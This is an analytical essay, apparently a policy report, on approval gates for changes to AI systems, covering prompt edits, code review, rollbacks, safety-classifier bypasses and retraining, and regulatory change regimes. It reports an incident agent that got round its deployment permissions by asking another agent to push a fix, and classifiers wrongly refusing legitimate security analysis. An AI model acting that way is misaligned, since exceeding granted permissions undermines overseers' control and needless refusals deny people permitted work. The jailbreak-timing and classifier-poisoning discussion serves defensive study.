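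Anthropic responded with stricter rules for the system prompt. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Under the new rules, an instruction intended for one model should reach only that model. For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic added a gradual rollout and a soak period, a wait for problems to emerge before the change goes further. More of its staff will also use the same build as customers.

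By July 2026 the prompt also had a code owner, an engineer who had to approve every change to it. Members of the Claude Code team described this to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. One of them said no when asked whether they could be completely confident that a prompt edit improved the product. The team was building evaluations for behaviour that irritates users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue.

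The team had also cut the prompt for its newest models by 80%, partly because strict instructions can confuse a model when they conflict with a user's request. A rule that is usually right can still do harm in some cases. The word limits may have failed in this way, although Anthropic has not explained exactly how they lowered the score. A shorter prompt gives the code owner fewer interactions to consider, which probably helps more than requiring a second approval would.

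Most of these controls could have caught the word limits, but they would have done less about the reasoning bug, which was in ordinary code. Anthropic also requires that enough employees try a new Claude Code feature and keep using it before it releases the feature. That is a good way to find out whether people like a feature, but it has a weakness similar to that of OpenAI's A/B test, because a flattering model could pass it too. The risk is smaller for a programming tool, whose users can check whether the code works.

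### What is known about reviewers' catch rates

One warning that OpenAI overruled and one bug that Anthropic's reviewers missed can't show what share of bad changes reviewers usually stop. They do suggest which kinds of faults different reviewers are likely to catch. OpenAI's testers used the product as a customer would and reacted to its overall manner, which no metric measured. Anthropic's reviewers had to find an error in code whose effects depended on parts they couldn't see.

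Automated review is taking over part of the reviewers' job. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of the company's proposed code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced its automated review tool. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. It once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. In the first worked example, where an open hole does 4 units of harm a day, that delay adds less than 0.06 units of harm.

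Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more useful figure. It reports that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website. Engineers had missed all of these. This figure measures what automated review adds to human review, but the added-risk formula uses the reverse, c, which is what human review adds to automated checks. Anthropic has not published a value for c, which probably falls as the tools improve and catch some of the faults that only people used to find.

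*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, describes a method that could measure c directly. Before trusting a new AI reviewer, staff try to slip malicious changes past it. A company could similarly plant harmless copies of past faults in its human reviewers' queue and remove them before release. If the automated checks missed 50 planted faults and people found 10 of them, c would be 0.2. The planted faults would have to include some that are hard to catch, such as a bug that appears only after an idle hour, or the estimate of c would be too high.

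The Claude Code team has meanwhile been reducing human review. One of its members told Willison that people stopped reviewing changes to some files once the tool was catching 100% of the issues there, which can only mean 100% of the issues anyone had found. The team adds changes that cause incidents to a test set for the tool, which guards well against repeats but less well against new kinds of fault. Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (October 2026) describes the goal as minimizing human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Humans still approve changes according to their risk, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) also reports.

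The early results look good. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that between June and September the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. Users are affected by the total, so a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean they have fewer problems. The team also got better models and better tests during the period, so it is hard to credit the improvement to any one part of the process.

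paddo's main objection is that every automated reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all miss the same things. In paddo's own records, a different company's or other second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and found a serious bug in 29. Clinton argues that Anthropic's reviewing agents do not share blind spots because each has a narrow task and its own information. paddo's count comes from one person's projects and a different set-up, so it can't settle how well Anthropic's agents do. It is still a reason to test the claim of independence, since five reviewers with the same blind spot are not much better than one.

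### Different rules for launches, fixes and rollbacks

In each of these cases, an approval gate could have covered the decisions to launch the change, release a new fix for it, and roll it back. Companies often apply one approval rule to all three because each alters the live service, but their risks are very different.

This example uses invented figures loosely based on the GPT-4o episode. The fault does 10 units of harm a day. Review catches a quarter of the harmful changes that automated checks miss (c = 0.25) and never rejects a good change (f = 0).

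- For the launch, users lose little by waiting, so h = 0.1. One update in ten is harmful (p = 0.1), and a bad one runs for four days (B = 40).
- For the prompt fix, h = 5, because the fix halves the harm. One in ten is harmful, but staff can replace the text within a day (B = 10).
- For the rollback, h = 10. The old version was working the week before, so the chance of a harmful surprise is only 1% (p = 0.01), with B = 40.

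| Decision | Harm that review prevents | Break-even delay | Added risk of a two-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1.0 | 10 days | −0.8 |
| Prompt fix | 0.25 | 1.2 hours | +9.75 |
| Rollback | 0.1 | 14 minutes | +19.9 |

Better reviewers would hardly change the result for the rollback. Even if they caught every harmful rollback, the break-even delay would be about an hour, because the old version has already been tested on real users and the new one is known to be causing harm.

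Someone should therefore have to approve a launch, and that approval should include permission to undo the launch. The engineer on duty could then roll the change back without asking again, and colleagues could review the decision afterwards. Engineers still have to keep the service stable during a rollback, but they can move traffic in stages without waiting for a committee.

New fixes fall in between because nobody has used them before. A one-line prompt edit can do serious damage, as incidents with xAI's Grok chatbot have shown, so a quick look by a colleague who is already awake is worth having, but an overnight wait for review is not. It would be a mistake for Anthropic to apply its soak periods to repairs, because a three-day soak before removing the word limits would have kept them in place for seven days instead of four.

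The case for human approval is stronger when an AI agent writes the fix. Clinton describes an agent that investigates Anthropic's incidents and can propose repairs but is not allowed to deploy them. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review step caught the attempt. The agent was trying to shorten an outage, but it was also getting around a limit on its permissions, which a company would want to know about even if the fix was good.

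Some rollbacks also need more thought. The old version may contain a security hole that the update closed, or be unable to read data written by the new version. Restoring an older safety classifier might allow dangerous requests that the newer one blocked. These rollbacks remove a protection, so they carry some of the risks of a launch. The person who approves the original release is well placed to spot such problems and say in advance which rollbacks need a second opinion.

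Permission to reverse a change helps little if nobody decides to do it. Anthropic could have restored the old reasoning effort on any day in March, but five weeks of complaints, notices and redesigned settings passed before it did. A launch plan could set a trigger for reversal in advance, such as a certain rise in complaints or in the share of users who switch the setting back by hand. Users also object to harmless changes, and a company that reversed all of those would struggle to improve its product. But a company can easily release a good change again a week after reversing it, while users can't recover the weeks they lose to a bad one.

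Someone should also confirm that the reversal has worked. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the word limits, a Reddit user reported finding the verbosity instructions still in the system prompt, according to InfoQ. Staff can compare the live prompt with the intended one in a few minutes, after the reversal, without delaying anything.

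## Safety classifiers: how quickly a bypass can be closed

The harm from a safety classifier bypass comes from people who look for one and may share it, so its use can grow while a fix waits for approval. OpenAI's flattering model and the Claude Code bug, by contrast, harmed people who weren't looking for a fault. But a hurried fix to a classifier can also make it block harmless requests that it used to allow.

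### How a classifier screens a conversation

Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained to enforce written rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ones used to keep Claude Opus 4 from helping with biological weapons. The rules divided uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly acceptable, and those that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons. Staff used the rules to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers check both the user's request and the model's answer during the conversation.

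Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a design that needs less, with a small probe that checks every exchange and a larger classifier as a second stage. The system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic. Anthropic also runs slower monitors after the model has answered. They can't stop an answer, but they have more time and computing power, so they can detect bypasses that the live classifiers missed.

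An operator can respond to a bypass by lowering the classifier's threshold. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, and the classifier currently blocks 80 of them along with 500 harmless requests. At a lower threshold, it might block 95 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests. The operator would stop 15 more attacks but wrongly refuse 4,500 more harmless requests. The classifier would still miss any attack that it scores as completely safe.

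Retraining changes the scores themselves, so the classifier can learn to recognise the new attack without blocking everything that resembles it. In an emergency, an operator could lower the threshold, retrain the classifier, and then restore the original threshold.

### From a report to a fix

The first step in closing a bypass is to confirm that it is real. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not defeated its classifiers. Neither side had published enough detail for outsiders to tell who was right.

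Staff also have to decide how urgent the fix is. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for bypasses that help with cyberattacks, and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored high, but the same bypass would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. Staff can raise a calculated score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

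Next, a language model writes many variations on the reported attack, and engineers retrain the classifier on these variations and on harmless requests. They then test whether the new version still misses attacks or wrongly blocks harmless requests.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. If deployment takes two days, it accounts for about 95% of the total time. Anthropic doesn't explain the delay. Some of that time may go to approval and some to technical work, since the company also has to update models that run on other companies' cloud platforms.

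### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of repairing a classifier from a handful of examples. Attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of release, so the paper examined how well a company could protect a model if it accepted that some attacks would succeed and concentrated on learning from them.

The researchers used three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, and screened requests to each with the same existing classifier. They chose six published attack strategies and gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations per strategy. The researchers measured how often new attacks succeeded, using both those strategies and altered versions that were not in the examples.

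Retraining the classifier worked best of the five defences they compared. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks like the observed examples and by 93.6% for the altered versions. When the researchers retrained on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated variations. A filter that searched for suspicious patterns of text also did well on familiar attacks, but much worse on altered ones.

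All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the original refusal rate. The test was also fairly easy. Its harmless requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that had been filtered to remove inappropriate material, so few were likely to resemble an attack. Retraining had used requests from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped.

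Anthropic's own test found a larger increase in wrongly blocked questions. The company took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier and split them by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half, since a real operator also has to use past attacks to stop future ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding more harmless biology examples to the training data would reduce these wrongful blocks.

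An operator that checks only its overall refusal rate could miss such an increase, because biology questions make up a small part of ordinary traffic. A tighter classifier most hurts people whose legitimate work is closest to the dangerous subject.

Peng and colleagues also say the method suits only cases where each failure does little damage and the company has time to respond. If a single answer could do great harm, a fix that arrives an hour later is too late, with or without an approval gate.

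### How long bypasses take to find and close

Anthropic invited the public to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early classifier. Of the 339 people who got past the classifier on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a universal bypass, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it has examined, but the effort required varies widely. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 10 minutes to bypass the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute's red-team lead said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that bypassing the latest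 models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider.

In a later test, UK AISI developed a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, The Decoder reports. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the institute found bypasses for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI mitigated the specific ones UK AISI reported.

Companies publish little about how quickly they close bypasses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CAISI, a US government body, found in July 2025. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but neither flaw was in a classifier. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about the company's biological safeguards. Some led OpenAI to retrain classifiers, but it doesn't say how long that took.

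| Test or report | Expert time to find a bypass | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's challenge, chemical weapons | At least 33 hours | Not stated |
| UK AISI, earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Not stated |
| UK AISI, later system, biological misuse | More than 7 hours | Not stated |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, security flaws | Not stated | One business day |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | Not stated |
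| Amazon, Claude Fable 5, cyber misuse | Not stated | About 18 days |

A company can also release a fix without anyone outside knowing whether it works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour bypass, but a configuration issue kept UK AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Anthropic argued in 2025 that the main danger came from bypasses anyone could find online, and that a person trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If both are true, closing each bypass within a day would keep interrupting the project, even if an expert could find a new one in an afternoon. It would help much less against a skilled attacker who keeps a bypass secret, or one who needs only a few answers.

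OpenAI gives another reason why the figures may overstate what real attackers can do. The company had turned off account bans for UK AISI's testers and given them inside information. By the end of the project, the search for a universal bypass set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. Banning an account also reduces misuse without blocking anyone else's requests.

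Anthropic expected effective public bypasses to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. If a new one appeared every ten days, the company would have one or two days to notice it and build, test, approve and deploy a fix. A 12-hour approval would take a quarter to half of that time.

### Who may change a classifier

Anthropic said in its 2025 reports that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require weeks or months of new research. If the evidence behind its safeguards changed significantly, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, had to investigate and act within 30 days. Anthropic has since issued a new version of that policy, so some of these arrangements may have changed.

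Neither report identifies who approves a classifier update. Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, along with cryptographic signatures and a designated team for the most sensitive parts. Anthropic doesn't say whether those rules also cover a classifier's threshold or training data. In 2026 it announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, but didn't say who would approve changes on its planned emergency path.

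OpenAI's account of its work with the two government institutes doesn't name an approver either, or set a deadline for updating classifiers. Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on the shared severity scale. The scale could help companies agree which bypasses are urgent, but the draft doesn't specify who may authorise a fix.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the days that deployment takes is spent on approval. A company could show this by publishing when it confirmed a bypass, when it finished testing the fix, when someone approved the fix and when the fix reached all users.

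### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers. For cybersecurity, it divided requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic blocks this until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
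- Lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow much of this but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign work, such as debugging, installing patches and investigating an attack, which the classifiers should allow.

Users see a notice when a classifier passes their request to a less capable model. In Fable 5's launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within days, Fable 5 answered it normally. Anthropic may have loosened the classifier, or the classifier may have been inconsistent.

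One safeguard made the model less effective at helping to develop competing AI models, without notifying the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company reversed course the day after launch, keeping the restriction but making it visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

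Anthropic released a fix for the bypass that Amazon found after the government had lifted its suspension of the model. The fix blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, since every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, h was close to zero and the tighter classifier may have done more harm to programmers than it prevented elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in calling the bypass minor, but its account shows why confirming that a bypass works isn't enough to justify a hasty fix.

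### Should tightening be fast and loosening slow?

A simple policy would let engineers tighten a classifier immediately but require approval to loosen one, because a mistake in tightening is easier to notice and undo. A person whose harmless request gets refused usually notices and can complain, and the operator can restore the old version. If a loosened classifier lets through instructions for a weapon, nobody complains, and the operator can't take the instructions back.

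Starting with a strict classifier can also get a useful model to the public sooner. Anthropic says the alternative to Fable 5's broad biology block was holding back the whole model for weeks or months.

But a wrong refusal can do serious damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack logs, but the models' safety systems blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. Yet investigating an attack is a benign use that Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to allow.

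Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished an analysis in hours that would normally have taken days. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that defenders "can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. None of these accounts connects the refusals to a particular classifier update, but they show that the harm from overblocking depends heavily on who gets blocked and when. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from certain blocks, but a company that applies only after an attack has begun may get its exemption too late.

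People seeking help in a crisis may be even harder to protect from overblocking. Someone who wants help to stay alive may use the same words as someone looking for a method of suicide. If a tightened filter blocks the person seeking help, they may leave without complaining, so the operator can't rely on complaints to reveal the mistake. Fable 5's biology classifier caused a milder form of this problem when it diverted questions about symptoms and test results, but those users still got an answer. An operator that tightens a self-harm filter could similarly pass blocked conversations to a model that offers support and emergency contacts.

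The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 had the same drawback for a different reason. Users who don't know that a classifier has acted can't report its mistakes. Fast tightening is therefore easier to defend when the operator tells users about each block and lets them challenge it.

Attackers can exploit the policy too. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) shows that they can use one kind of automatic blocking against ordinary users. *Rapid Poison* (2026) finds that someone who plants a small share of the reports used in Rapid Response can corrupt the retrained classifier. If an operator tightened its filter after every report, outsiders could determine what its customers may ask.

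Staff can reject many false reports by trying to reproduce them, which takes minutes if automated. But a malicious report may contain a real attack, so the operator also needs to test each update on harmless requests about the same subject. The operator could also limit how much any one source contributes to the training data. These checks protect against manipulation better than approval by a manager who sees only that the new classifier blocks the reported attack.

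Even honest reports can gradually make a classifier too strict if it is easier to tighten than to loosen. In Anthropic's test, one round of retraining raised wrong refusals of biology questions by 3.6 percentage points. If five updates each did the same, the rate would double from 17.9% to about 36%, although each increase might look acceptable on its own. An operator could prevent this by setting a maximum rate of wrong refusals for each subject, so that engineers who tighten one part of a classifier have to reduce wrong refusals elsewhere.

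A temporary tightening also needs a plan for removing it. If an engineer lowers the threshold in an emergency, whoever authorises the change can agree in advance to restore the old threshold once the retrained classifier passes its tests. An automatic expiry date would be risky, because an attacker could wait for the old bypass to start working again. A deadline for human review would avoid that problem.

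### What a 12-hour sign-off adds

The added-risk formula can show when to delay tightening a classifier. In this invented example, a service receives a million legitimate requests a day, and attackers successfully use a bypass N times a day. Each wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm, and each successful use of the bypass does 20.

An update would close the bypass but has a one in ten chance of also blocking a share w of legitimate requests (p = 0.1). Sign-off takes 12 hours (d = 0.5). The reviewer catches half of the faulty updates that automated tests miss (c = 0.5) and never rejects a good one (f = 0). Without a reviewer, staff would take two days to notice a faulty update and withdraw it.

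The bypass does 20N units of harm a day, so the 12-hour wait adds 10N. To find B, the harm of a faulty update, it is necessary to remember that even a faulty update closes the bypass. Its net harm over two days is

B = 2 × (1,000,000w − 20N)

The added risk is therefore

10N − 0.1 × 0.5 × B = 12N − 100,000w

If the bypass does more harm per day than the wrong refusals, B is negative and even the faulty update is better than none. A sensible reviewer would approve it, so the review would prevent nothing and the added risk would be 10N.

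| Uses of the bypass per day (N) | w = 0.1% | w = 0.5% | w = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +20 | −380 | −1,880 |
| 100 | +1,000 | +700 | −800 |
| 1,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 |

If a faulty update wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests, or 5,000 a day, human approval adds more risk than it removes once attackers use the bypass more than about 42 times a day.

Better automated tests favour deploying updates without a sign-off, even for rarely used bypasses. Suppose engineers run each update on a large sample of recent legitimate requests, and the reviewer then catches only a tenth of the remaining faulty updates (c = 0.1). With ten uses a day and w at 0.5%, the risk added by the sign-off rises from −380 to +4, so the sign-off no longer helps. By Anthropic's 2025 figures, evaluating a new classifier took one to two hours, much less than the 12 hours in this example.

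The Hugging Face case strengthens the argument for the sign-off. Suppose five of the 5,000 requests wrongly blocked each day come from companies under attack, and each of those refusals does 1,000 units of harm. The daily harm from a faulty update then roughly doubles, and the sign-off is worthwhile up to about 83 uses of the bypass a day instead of 42. But the operator could add attack logs to its automated tests, which would protect those companies without making every fix wait 12 hours.

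The same method can be used to limit how long review should delay loosening a classifier. Suppose loosening it would end 5,000 wrong refusals a day (h = 5,000), there is a 5% chance that the change would let serious misuse through, and review catches half of such mistakes. If the misuse would do 100 million units of harm, as help with a biological weapon might, the break-even delay is 500 days, so several weeks of expert review is easy to justify. If the change only lets defenders analyse attack logs and a mistake would do 100,000 units of harm, the break-even delay is 12 hours. A rule that makes every loosening wait for the same committee would treat these two changes alike.

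## Regulators: approving each change or approving the procedure

A company can shorten its own approval queue by hiring reviewers or changing its rules, but not a government's. Three US arrangements handle this differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get advance approval for a plan of future changes. FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, is replacing approval of significant changes with notification. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for two AI models that customers were already using.

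### Medical devices: approving a plan of changes

Medical device makers generally have to send the FDA a new submission each time they significantly modify a device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. That rule is awkward for AI software, which a maker may want to retrain whenever better data becomes available.

A predetermined change control plan avoids the repeated submissions. As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, the maker includes the plan in its initial marketing application. If FDA authorises it, the maker can later carry out the changes it describes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

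- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

In a hypothetical case, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan describes retraining the program on images from them. The methods section explains where the images will come from, which scans the maker will reserve for testing, and how accurate the retrained program must be. The impact assessment covers the risk that the program will get better on new scanners but worse on old ones. When the new scanners arrive, the maker retrains the program, tests it, and releases the update if it passes.

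If the maker also wants the program to find tumours, the maker must make a new submission, because that is a significant change the plan doesn't describe.

Such a plan can avoid the harm done while updates wait for review, which the added-risk formula estimates. Suppose a regulator takes 90 days to review each update, and each update corrects an error that does 1 unit of harm a day. Suppose also that one in ten updates that pass the maker's tests is harmful, and the regulator catches a fifth of those. Reviewing every update then removes more risk than it adds only if a harmful update does more than 90 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 4,500 units of harm. A plan eliminates the 90-day wait. The regulator no longer reviews each update, but it has already influenced the tests that every update must pass.

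A medical error could exceed 4,500 units if many hospitals used the program and nobody noticed the fault for months. A plan for such a device therefore needs both tests before release and a way to detect harm afterward.

The main weakness of these plans is that a maker can describe only the changes it foresees. Periodic retraining is easy to describe in advance, but an unexpected fault may need a repair that the plan doesn't cover. The maker must then use the slow route just when delay does the most harm.

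The FDA reduces this problem for security patches. Its 2017 guidance covers software changes to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. Under this guidance, a manufacturer generally does not need to make a new submission for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, provided the change has no other effect on the device. An ordinary operating system patch would often qualify, but retraining a diagnostic model to resist manipulated images might not, because retraining could also change the model's diagnoses.

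There is more evidence about the design of these plans than about their results. FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the 2024 version differed little from the earlier draft, except that its title covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. FDA's summary of the current guidance gives no figures for how many makers have plans or how much time the plans have saved.

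### Cloud services: from permission to notification

Until recently, FedRAMP required a cloud provider to get permission for each significant change, one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* sets out the old procedure. The provider first discussed the change with the official who had authorised the service for an agency. It then wrote a request, and an outside assessor wrote a plan for testing the change. The provider could make the change only after the official had approved both documents. Afterwards the assessor tested the result, and the official could require the provider to fix the change or roll it back.

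This procedure applied to larger repairs but never to routine patches. FedRAMP gives the example of a provider that replaces all its physical firewalls to remove a vulnerability, which is too unusual to count as routine. The provider would have had to keep using the vulnerable firewalls until the official approved the request.

In April 2025, FedRAMP proposed to end most of these approvals. FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* calls the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that raised costs, slowed the government's adoption of new technology and made services less secure by obstructing improvements. The process had also encouraged providers to run separate versions of their services for government customers. FedRAMP added that no single agency should block improvements to a service that other agencies share. The case is plausible, but the proposal gives no figures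 for how long approvals took or how many harmful changes they had stopped.

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers would no longer have to ask the government's permission to improve their own services. The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026). Providers could adopt them from 4 July 2026, and those with existing certifications must move to them during 2027. The rules divide changes into four types.

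| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules | Nothing, beyond keeping records |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agencies' data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days afterwards |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on agencies' data | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result |
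| Certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change immediately and supply the paperwork and assessment afterwards. FedRAMP can require a provider under a formal corrective action plan to get advance approval for changes again.

The final 2026 rules are looser than the 2025 draft. The draft barred a provider from making a transformative change until an outside assessor had agreed and the provider had discussed it at two monthly meetings. Under the final rules, a provider "should" have an assessor review the plan, but only where a security decision needs human judgement.

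Notification can still be slow. Thirty business days is about six weeks, which could be longer than some approvals took. A provider that gives notice while still designing the change can keep working on it for much of that time. But if nobody can refuse the change, a notice period prevents harm only if agencies raise a problem that the provider then fixes, or if they protect themselves, for instance by keeping sensitive data out of the new feature.

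The routine category may also include dangerous changes. FedRAMP's examples of routine work include updating the signatures that security software uses to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update to its detection rules was much like these, and it crashed millions of computers. FedRAMP expects routine changes to have no major effect on availability, but CrowdStrike expected the same of its update. How often a provider makes a type of change is a poor guide to how much damage it could do if every customer receives it at once.

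### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban took effect immediately and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

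The letter gave very little explanation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce didn't identify any military use enabled by the models.

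Officials and Anthropic later gave fuller accounts:

- Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report of a bypass.
- The administration's position was that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed there had been no review by other departments, and said that this kind of letter didn't require one.

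Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

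It is uncertain whether Anthropic had to change its safeguards to get the models back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in the letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of them mentions the new classifier that Anthropic had when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic says that it trained the classifier while "working closely with the government", but doesn't call it a condition of the models' return.

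### What the suspension cost and prevented

Unlike a delayed fix, a suspension stops people from exploiting the flaw, but it also takes the model away from everyone else. Each day of waiting then mostly harms legitimate users, some of whom were using the model to defend computer systems.

How much harm the suspension prevented depends on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose that attackers using the bypass would do 100 units of harm a day, and that legitimate users lose 50 units a day without the model. If attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, an 18-day suspension prevents a net 900 units of harm. If nine in ten attackers can switch to another model, the suspension prevents only 10 units a day and does a net 720 units of harm over the 18 days.

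Anthropic's tests, in which weaker models reproduced the results in Amazon's report, point to the second case. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and Kessler insisted that the government makes its own assessments. But Kessler's reported testimony includes no findings from the assessment, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

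The government could probably have reduced the risk with a narrower demand. Anthropic could have lowered the classifier's threshold for the kind of request in Amazon's report while it retrained the classifier. This would have diverted more of programmers' harmless requests to a weaker model, but most users would have kept Fable 5.

The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives answers, not the model's weights, and the export control bureau had previously held that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

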